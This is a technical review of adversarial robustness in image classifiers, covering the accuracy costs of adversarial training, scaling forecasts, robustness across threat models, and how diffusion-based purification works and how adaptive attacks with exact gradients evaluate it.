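### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely the clean accuracy of a comparable network trained in the ordinary way. *VanillaBench* adds that figure for the 186 models on RobustBench at the time. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is, on average, than that of an ordinary network with the same architecture and that of the best ordinary network on record.

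| Dataset and threat model | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap, same architecture | Gap, best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The same-architecture figures are approximate because, for 94 models, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design. The benchmark uses the accuracy of a related network instead. Excluding these models reduces the gap on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points, though that figure is based on only ten models. The other gaps change by about half a point or less.

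The comparison probably understates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Many of the accuracies for ordinary networks come from the papers that introduced the architectures, while about a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ were trained on extra data. An ordinary network trained on the same data with a modern method would likely be more accurate than the benchmark's reference.

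Newer robust models lose less accuracy on clean images. Among CIFAR-10 models designed to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, mean clean accuracy rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust models average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average 21 points below the best ordinary network.

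Whether adversarial training is worth this loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an attack always fools the ordinary network and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The average robust model for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ has a robust accuracy of 53.44%, so it gains 53.44 points on attacked images and loses 7.59 points on unaltered images. It makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary network only if attackers have altered more than about 12% of its inputs. The same calculation gives thresholds of 15% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-100.

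Few systems are attacked that often. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, note that a self-driving car passes mostly ordinary street signs, so its designers may well prefer the more accurate network. The more robust network may be the better choice if a mistake under attack does far more damage than an ordinary one. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) accordingly suggests such measures mainly for models with security uses.

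### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that the trade-off may be inherent in the data. Their argument rests on an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is a small positive number.

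With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature indicates the right label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak features to be more accurate than that. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the weak features' means to the wrong side of zero, which makes their average wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time under this attack, because 0.06 is small next to the feature's size of 1.

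No classifier can do much better on both clean and robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least four times in five here too, but now they are wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

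Critics questioned whether this task resembles image classification. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The attacked input looks like a typical member of the other class, so changing the label is arguably correct.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a classifier that is both accurate and robust could exist for real images. They compared each CIFAR-10 training image with the closest one from another class. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. On a subset of ImageNet, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance was 0.180, compared with a budget of 0.005.

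If images of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate under any perturbation smaller than r by picking the class nearest to the input. The perturbed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the perturbation budget.

This result is weaker than it seems, because a distance of 0.212 means only that two images differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in at least one of their 3,072 values, which is true of almost any two photographs. The proof also relies on a classifier built from every possible image of each class, whereas a network learns only from its training images.

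In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) used another artificial task to prove that a robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. Every input has several strong features, each either +1 or −1, and one weak feature whose sign always matches the label. The strong features also determine the label, through a table that assigns an arbitrary label to each combination of their values. A classifier that reads the weak feature is always right on clean data, but an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to know the table.

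With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the proof uses 22 strong features, and the table has about 4.2 million entries. The training data cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method can only guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy stays below 51%. Yet the classes are well separated, since two inputs with different labels always differ by 2 in at least one strong feature.

With enough data, even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would be accurate and robust. But the number of examples that guarantees this grows exponentially with the number of input values. For 3,072 values and a margin of 0.1, that number exceeds 10³⁰⁷².

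Experiments on real images also point to a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly, but it classified only 83.51% of the clean test images correctly. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.58% to 52.32% with little change in clean accuracy. It did not improve the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training. Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

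They also found directions in which real images vary very little but which still allow good ordinary classification, much like the weak features in the first artificial task. Tsipras and colleagues therefore seem to be right that ordinary networks owe some of their accuracy to faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. Even so, most of the accuracy loss in robust networks looks avoidable on CIFAR-10 with enough images and training time. The larger vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, close to the 96.00% that *VanillaBench* lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Nobody has yet shown the same for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

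### What more computation buys

If data is the bottleneck, the natural remedy is to generate more of it and train larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in seven grades of quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when synthetic images match real ones perfectly. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

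L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and a and b are fitted exponents. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E remains no matter how large both become. B and E depend on image quality, and each is a constant times a power of (1 + FID). The fitted value of E is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76.

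The formula accurately predicted losses on two grades of images left out of the fit. It also led to better networks. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, and the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

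The formula predicts that matching human performance on this benchmark would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is several hundred million times the computation used for the top RobustBench entry, and would take 25,000 leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Both forecasts extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The plateau also depends partly on the chosen formula, which has a built-in minimum loss. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law without a minimum. For images with an FID of 1.76, it gives a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the first formula's minimum of 0.56. The experiments cannot show which formula is right at that scale.

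A small human study also suggested a limit. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network, and they were right on about 64% of them on average. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. One picture of a horse had changed so much that people no longer called it a horse. A stricter count treated an image as valid if two of the four classifiers, or one confident person, labelled it correctly. By that count, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer on 39% of these. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%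 and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The attack does not explain all the human errors. People were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 images, but their remaining errors still equalled about 3% of the test set. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and sometimes hard to recognise. Three participants from the research team are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the study shows that 100% accuracy is an unreasonable target at this perturbation budget. On the valid images, a gap of 17 points remains between the network and people.

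Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) also found slow returns on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 models and found that the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.01, so ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 71.6%. They used at most a million synthetic images, so a lack of data may have held back their larger networks. The larger vision transformer by Wu and colleagues has since scored 1.3 points higher than the best WideResNet that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. A different architecture can therefore help a little, but nobody has trained a network large enough to test the predicted plateau.

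Results from other settings are more encouraging. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study of pretrained vision models, found that the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But the study used random perturbations, overlaid shapes and objects, and corrupted or restyled images, all of which are much weaker attacks than PGD.

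*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training language models need before an attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. On a film-review task, the computation required grew more slowly than model scale, with a fitted exponent of 0.35 and a wide margin of error. Training against a weaker attack did not reach the target at any model size. These results do not contradict the forecasts by Bartoldson and colleagues, because reaching a fixed target on a simple text task is little evidence about a ceiling on CIFAR-10 robustness.

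### Protection against one kind of change

All these CIFAR-10 scores come from tests that use the same threat model as the training. Robustness drops sharply when the attacker uses a different one. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compiles results for a 50-layer CIFAR-10 network trained in several ways, mostly from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. Two of the attacks are versions of AutoAttack, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 1, which is twice the usual size. The third, StAdv, is a spatial attack that bends the picture slightly by shifting pixels instead of recolouring them.

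| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Against ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Against spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Against all three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| Perceptual | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks loses 30 points when the attacker switches to ℓ2 and 44 points under the spatial attack. Training against the spatial attack gives almost no protection from the other two. Protection transfers well only from ℓ2 training to ℓ∞ attacks, where the ℓ2-trained network comes within ten points of the one trained against ℓ∞.

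An ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixel values by far more than the ℓ∞ limit, and a spatial attacker can do the same by slightly shifting a sharp edge between black and white. A network trained only within the ℓ∞ budget never learns from such images, which helps explain the numbers.

Training on all three attacks helps, but the resulting network is 14 to 23 percentage points less accurate against each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. An attacker who can choose the best attack for each image would reduce its accuracy to 25.7% or less.

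Part of the reason is probably that each added threat model rules out more of the patterns a network could use, much as the attacker in the example by Tsipras and colleagues rules out the weak features. Each one also enlarges the region around an image that the network has to classify correctly. Another probable reason is that nobody can list every attack in advance. For example, an attack that changes only an image's low frequencies defeats both an adversarially trained model and diffusion purification.

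Perceptual training is meant to defend against attacks that were not specified in advance. It measures the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the activations inside a neural network, as a rough substitute for how visible the change is to a person. Although the training used none of the three attacks, the resulting network did better against each than the one trained on all three, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.4%. A later method in the same comparison, Adversarial CRAIG, kept at least 33.9% accuracy under every attack, which is still well below what the specialist networks achieve on the attacks they were trained against.

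Measured robustness falls when models are tested against more attacks. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Talluri reports that accuracy under the worst of these attacks was below random guessing. That result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, but in a narrower test across several norms, Talluri still found that the worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models was 23.5 points below their average robustness.

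### Do robust networks see more as people do?

A network that recognised objects as people do would not need training on every possible change. Some evidence suggested that adversarial training might bring networks closer to this. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most affect a robust network's loss trace an object's visible features much better than those of an ordinary network. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the resemblance to human recognition is limited.

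Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to find pictures that pairs of them classified differently. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and another a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures chosen to separate it from another network, each network's label matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

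The coin-toss result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two networks disagree on every picture. Exactly one of them therefore matches any person's answer, so the four scores must average 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

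Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for such differences. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. After repeating this many times, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about ten for real photographs of one class. The images that the network confidently labels as cats therefore spread through almost the whole space of possible images, so any picture of a dog is close to one of them.

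Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer such directions, but even the most robust networks had far more than real photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness will require closing this gap. Their evidence is a correlation and a simplified geometric model, so having fewer directions could be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

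## How does diffusion purification try to remove a perturbation?

Purification cleans each image before classification and, unlike adversarial training, leaves the classifier unchanged. Early purifiers such as PixelDefend used weaker generative models. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model instead.

The approach is attractive because one purifier can protect many classifiers without retraining them. The diffusion model also learns only from clean images, so its developers do not have to anticipate a particular attack.

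### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model is built around a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. To make training examples, the trainer adds random noise to ordinary pictures. Time t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and the noisy version of an image x at time t is:

x_t = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · z

Here z is a fresh random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor a(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0, so the picture fades as the noise grows. A noise rate sets how fast a(t) falls. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), the source of DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model, this rate rises steadily from 0.1 to 20, which gives a(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²).

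At t = 0.1, the formula multiplies the image by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so this standard deviation is about 41 on the 0–255 scale. The image looks very grainy but is still recognisable.

The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise z. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. Given a prediction ẑ, rearranging the first formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

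x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a(t)) · ẑ) / √a(t)

This works well when there is little noise. Under heavy noise, many different pictures could have produced the same x_t, and the estimate is a blurry average of them. Diffusion models therefore usually remove the noise in many small steps, often 1,000 for the whole range of t. Step k of the standard reverse process, known as DDPM, is:

x_{k−1} = (x_k − b_k / √(1 − a_k) · ẑ) / √(1 − b_k) + √b_k · z′

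Here a_k is the value of a(t) at step k, b_k is the small noise variance the forward process adds at that step, and z′ is fresh noise. The step adds some noise back, but the overall noise level falls slightly. Running the full sequence from pure noise produces a new picture. A deterministic alternative, DDIM, leaves out the fresh noise and can skip most of the steps.

### The DiffPure procedure

DiffPure runs only the last part of this process:

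1. Add noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen time t*.
2. Run the reverse steps from t* back to 0.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, which means 100 reverse steps. Classifying one image took 10.56 seconds on a data-centre chip, about 190 times as long as without purification, which they acknowledged was too slow for real-time use. Later work made purification much faster. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that cutting DDIM from 100 reverse steps to one lowered clean accuracy from 93.50% to 91.80% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

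t* must add enough noise to remove the perturbation without losing the details that identify the image's class. If those details are lost, the reverse process fills in others that may belong to another class. *NADD* (2026) calls this failure purification error. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. Robust accuracy first rose with t* and then fell, and the best t* ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 across three kinds of attack.

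The defence depends somewhat on the expected attack, since someone has to choose t*. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each image. It bases the level on the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability that the diffusion model assigns to an image. The score tends to be larger for attacked images than for clean ones.

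*NAPPure* (2025) points out that standard purification also assumes the attack is something added to the image, which poorly describes some changes, such as bending the picture. Nie and colleagues noted that their method, DiffPure, cannot defend against changes of colour.

### Does the noise drown the perturbation?

Nie and colleagues supported their method with a theorem that, as noise is added to clean and attacked images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their two distributions keeps falling unless the distributions are already identical. They concluded that the noise "washes out" the perturbation.

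The theorem is correct, but it does not establish how close the two distributions are at the chosen t*. We can check this for a single image by comparing the perturbation with the added noise. A perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value becomes 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1. At t = 0.1 it has shrunk to 0.059, which is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation in any one pixel value (0.322).

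But the perturbation is a pattern across 3,072 values. If we multiply each value by the sign of the perturbation at that position and add up the results, the perturbation contributes 3,072 × 0.059, or about 180. The noise mostly cancels, so its contribution has a standard deviation of only about √3,072 × 0.322, or 18. The perturbation's contribution is therefore about ten standard deviations of the noise. The same arithmetic makes linear classifiers vulnerable to small changes in many inputs.

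| Time t* | Image multiplied by | Noise (standard deviation) | Perturbation relative to noise, one value | Perturbation relative to noise, along its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.172 | 0.36 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.947 | 0.322 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.811 | 0.585 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.960 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

At t* = 0.1, someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could distinguish a noisy clean copy from a noisy attacked copy with only about one error in six million tries. Adding enough noise to hide the perturbation would take a t* of about 0.5, which would leave little of the picture. The perturbation is even harder to hide in larger images. With DiffPure's ImageNet settings (t* = 0.15 and a budget of 4/255), the perturbation of a 224 × 224 image is about 23 times the standard deviation of the noise along the perturbation's direction.

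The theorem compares the whole collection of clean images with the whole collection of attacked ones, and these may overlap more than a single image and its attacked copy do. Even a perfect overlap would not guarantee correct answers. If an attacker could turn every truck into a car and every car into a truck, the two collections might match exactly, with a divergence of zero, yet every label would be wrong.

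A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one, but the limit is very loose. It is the sum of three terms, the size of the perturbation and two others that grow with t*, so it can never be smaller than the perturbation. With the CIFAR-10 settings and 95% confidence, the first two of the three terms add up to about 15 in ℓ2 distance on the 0–1 scale, while the perturbation is at most 1.74.

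Purification may still work, because the denoiser may well discard the perturbation along with the noise, even though it is not designed to detect perturbations. But the noise itself does not erase the perturbation, so any robustness has to come from the denoiser or from the randomness of the process.

### Projection onto natural images

The usual explanation is that the reverse process moves an image towards the natural images the model was trained on. A perturbation makes the image slightly unnatural, so the process should remove it. *DensePure* (2022) proves that the reverse process recovers the clean image with high probability if the data distribution is dense enough around it. Real images may not meet this condition.

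Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the simplest version of the explanation, that purification moves an attacked image back towards the clean original. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and then purified them. Purification raised the average ℓ2 distance to the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. It also lowered the similarity in visible structure from 0.965 to 0.796, where 1 means identical. The same thing happened on ImageNet, with other attacks, and with random noise in place of an attack.

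This rules out the idea that purification works by restoring the original image, but it does not rule out projection altogether, because the purified image could be a different natural picture of the same object. As a group, purified images did become statistically more like clean ones, as measured by FID. But across purifiers and noise levels, a better FID did not reliably accompany higher robustness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purification more often smooths or redirects a perturbation than reverses it.

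### Randomness that hides the best attack

The rival explanation for purification's measured robustness is that the attacker does not know which random numbers the purifier will draw. DiffPure's first tests gave some support for this, since replacing the random reverse process with a deterministic one reduced its measured robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects by giving the attacker the random draws in advance. They attacked a DDPM purifier on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using EOT when some of the draws were unknown.

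| What the attacker knows besides the model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No random draws | 47.27% |
| Draws used to add noise | 45.41% |
| Draws used in the reverse steps | 35.25% |
| All draws | 16.80% |

Most of the robustness disappears once the attacker knows every random draw. With DDIM, where only the added noise is random, an attacker who knew that noise could remove almost all of the robustness. Liu and colleagues concluded that purifiers mainly avoid the most effective attack directions and are poor at removing perturbations.

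Yuezhang and Wei found the same pattern and measured its cause. The random draws affected the purified image about 170 times as much as the choice of perturbation did. The best perturbation for one set of draws had a correlation of only 0.08 with the best one for another set. EOT raised this only to 0.17, which is still weak. In their tests, robust accuracy was 59.3% under PGD with EOT but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same draws.

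Yuezhang and Wei call the effect of randomness gradient masking and count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness, but Liu and colleagues argue that the randomness gives real protection. When they attacked 128 known sets of draws at once, the perturbation raised the loss much less than one made for a single set, so there may be no perturbation that works well against all draws.

Liu and colleagues have the stronger argument if the attacker gets one attempt and cannot predict the draws. In the usual white-box threat model, the draws are also secret, so an attack that uses them is better seen as a diagnostic test. But the protection is weaker if the attacker can try again. A perturbation that works on 30% of draws will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time.

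### What remains without the randomness

Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows all the random draws, and Yuezhang and Wei attribute it to compression. With the draws fixed, they purified many slightly different versions of one image. The results were closer together than the inputs, with the typical distance from the centre of the group falling from 1.00 to 0.24.

Purification therefore moves the whole neighbourhood of an image and shrinks it, and the shrinking makes a perturbation less likely to reach a boundary between classes. More noise and more reverse steps shrink the perturbation further. At t* = 0.01, a random perturbation kept 55% of its length and robust accuracy with fixed draws was 0.1%. At t* = 0.05 the figures were 30% and 8.6%, and at t* = 0.15 they were 20% and 35.3%.

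A rough calculation shows why the protection is modest. At t* = 0.1, a perturbation keeps about 23% of its length, so a budget of 8/255 shrinks to the equivalent of about 2/255, which is still enough to fool an ordinary classifier on many images. The calculation probably overstates the protection, because the 23% is an average over random directions. Yuezhang and Wei found that purification largely preserves changes that turn one natural-looking image into another, and an attacker can search for such changes.

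Compression also does not need the added noise. Running only the reverse process gave 34.9% robust accuracy with fixed draws at t* = 0.1, compared with 23.7% for the full procedure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the forward noise is mainly responsible for removing the perturbation. The evidence so far suggests that randomness and compression both contribute, with randomness accounting for most of the measured robustness.

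### Guided purification

Several variants are designed to avoid the compromise in choosing t*. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) adds more noise but steers each reverse step towards the input image. Because an attacked image differs only slightly from the clean one, this steering should preserve the content. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) starts from pure noise, so the input image affects the result only through the steering.

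*MimicDiffusion* (2023) objects that guidance towards the incoming image can bring the perturbation back, because that image contains it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, guidance made little difference. Robust accuracy was 40.82% without it and 40.97% or 38.18% with it, depending on how the method measured closeness to the incoming image.

*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) instead uses a robust classifier to guide the denoising, so it doesn't rely only on closeness to the input. However, this requires training a robust classifier, and part of purification's original appeal was avoiding that.

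### Training the purifier on attacks

ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model by Li and colleagues, tackles the mismatch that the noise calculation revealed. An ordinary diffusion model learns to clean up noisy versions of clean images, but a purifier receives noisy versions of attacked ones. ADBM trains on the second kind. Its training input is:

√a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · z + c(t) · δ

The factor c(t) makes the perturbation δ fully present at the start of the reverse process and absent at the end. The network learns to recover the clean image x at every stage in between, and so to remove the perturbation together with the noise. To find δ, the trainer runs three steps of PGD against the denoiser and a fixed classifier together. This fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

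Under the same adaptive attack, ADBM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 47.7% for ℓ∞ perturbations, the kind used in its training. It also raised robust accuracy from 60.8% to 63.3% for ℓ2 perturbations, which it had not trained on. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.9%. The fine-tuned purifier also worked with classifiers that were not used in its training.

Li and colleagues prove that ADBM would remove perturbations perfectly if its training loss reached zero. But, as with adversarial training, a low loss on the attacks found during training does not ensure a low loss on stronger ones. A similar method developed by Liu and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 47.27% to 51.46%. It also helped when the attacker knew all the random draws, which suggests that the purifier had become better at removing perturbations.

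### Purification by optimisation

Other methods replace the fixed sequence of reverse steps with a search for an image that is both close to the input and probable under the diffusion model. They improve the candidate image a little in each round.

Most of these methods use one noise level per round. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine several. In its two-level form, TARO adds a little noise to the current image and denoises it, which gives a fine estimate f. It then does the same with more noise, which gives a coarse estimate c. The coarse estimate contains less of the perturbation but has lost detail, while the fine one keeps the detail and more of the perturbation. TARO moves the image towards this target:

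target = c + γ · (f − c)

The target lies between the two estimates when γ is between 0 and 1, and beyond the fine estimate when γ is above 1. For example, if a pixel is 0.40 in the coarse estimate and 0.46 in the fine one, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 0.49. A larger γ restores more detail but amplifies errors in the difference between the estimates.

TARO needs no adversarial examples for training and improved on earlier purifiers against ℓ∞ attacks, but ℓ2 perturbations were harder to correct without extra terms in the objective. Such a defence is hard to test, because each round depends on the one before and the attacker has to follow the gradient through the whole search. Wesego and Rooshenas found that attacks that don't do this fully can make optimisation-based purifiers look far more robust than they are.

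## Does diffusion purification hold against attackers who know of it?

Diffusion purification holds only in part against attackers who know of it. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks with correct gradients have since cut this to between 39% and 48%, and to 17% if fooling the classifier in any one run counts as a success. An attack that limits how visible the change is, instead of how large it is, reduces robust accuracy to nearly zero.

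The first tests overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification for two reasons. The attacks used a poor approximation of the gradient because the exact gradient did not fit in memory. The testers also purified each finished adversarial image only once, although the purifier gives a different result every time.

### Getting the exact gradient

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every operation between the input and the class scores. Storing them is easy for an ordinary classifier, which runs its network once. DiffPure runs a large denoising network 100 times in a row on a CIFAR-10 image, so the software would have to store the intermediate results of all 100 passes at once.

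Nie and colleagues got around this with the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs little memory. Other testers used BPDA. In 2023, Lee and Kim proposed using a surrogate purifier that takes fewer, longer steps. The attacker computes the gradient through the surrogate, then sends the finished image through the real purifier.

Gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving method from network training, makes the exact gradient affordable:

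1. Run the purifier forwards, and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Go to the last step, reload the image that went into it, and run that one step again with the same noise.
3. Compute the gradient through this step and throw away the intermediate results.
4. Pass the gradient on to the step before, and repeat until the gradient reaches the original input.

By the chain rule, checkpointing gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation. A hundred saved CIFAR-10 images come to 307,200 numbers, or about 1.2 megabytes. Checkpointing takes longer, though, because every step runs twice. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured time and memory use on a related purifier. Checkpointing took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, but its memory use stayed flat, while ordinary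 backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

The method is easy to implement incorrectly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) reported faults in all the earlier implementations. Because of rounding, a standard software library stores the time t slightly differently from the code that reruns the steps, so the second run does not quite match the first. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. DiffHammer, an attack designed for purifiers, saved images from short steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been longer. Earlier attacks also averaged gradients over too few random runs, typically 10 to 20, although the average kept getting steadier up to about 64 runs.

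Still, using the exact gradient accounts for less of the drop in robust accuracy than these faults suggest. With one run per image, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64% under the adjoint method, 48.28% under the surrogate and 48.05% under the exact gradient. By 2023, then, a decent approximation had already removed nearly all of the overestimate. The exact gradient helps more when the test combines many runs. It brought robust accuracy to 39.45% instead of 43.75% in a comparison by Kassis and colleagues, and to 41.76% instead of 50.59% in one by Du and colleagues. BPDA hardly works against DiffPure, leaving its robust accuracy at 86.08% under the same protocol.

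### Judging a defence that gives different answers

If an attacked image fools the classifier on a fixed share of the purifier's runs, whether the attack counts as a success depends on how many runs the tester makes and how they combine the results. The table gives the chance of success under four rules, assuming independent runs.

| Share of runs that fail | One run | Any of ten runs | Majority of ten | Majority of 128 |
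|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 17% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 63% | 99% |

Running the test once on each of several hundred images gives a fair estimate of how often a single submission succeeds, so Kassis and colleagues are too harsh in calling the single-run test statistically invalid. But the estimate is noisy when there are few images. Du and colleagues tested the same 60 images three times and got robust accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 runs per image, the three results lay between 55.00% and 58.33%.

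More importantly, a single run doesn't show what happens when real attackers try again. A spammer or phisher can resubmit the same message until it gets through, while a login system may lock the attacker out after ten failures. The "any of ten" rule is meant to cover these repeated attempts.

In a majority vote, the defender purifies every image many times and uses the most common label. Kassis and colleagues recommend this as the normal way to use a purifier. An attacker then gains almost nothing by resubmitting an image, because the label hardly varies between submissions. Voting also takes longer. On one data-centre chip, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds with one run, 6.5 seconds with ten and 26.5 seconds with 128.

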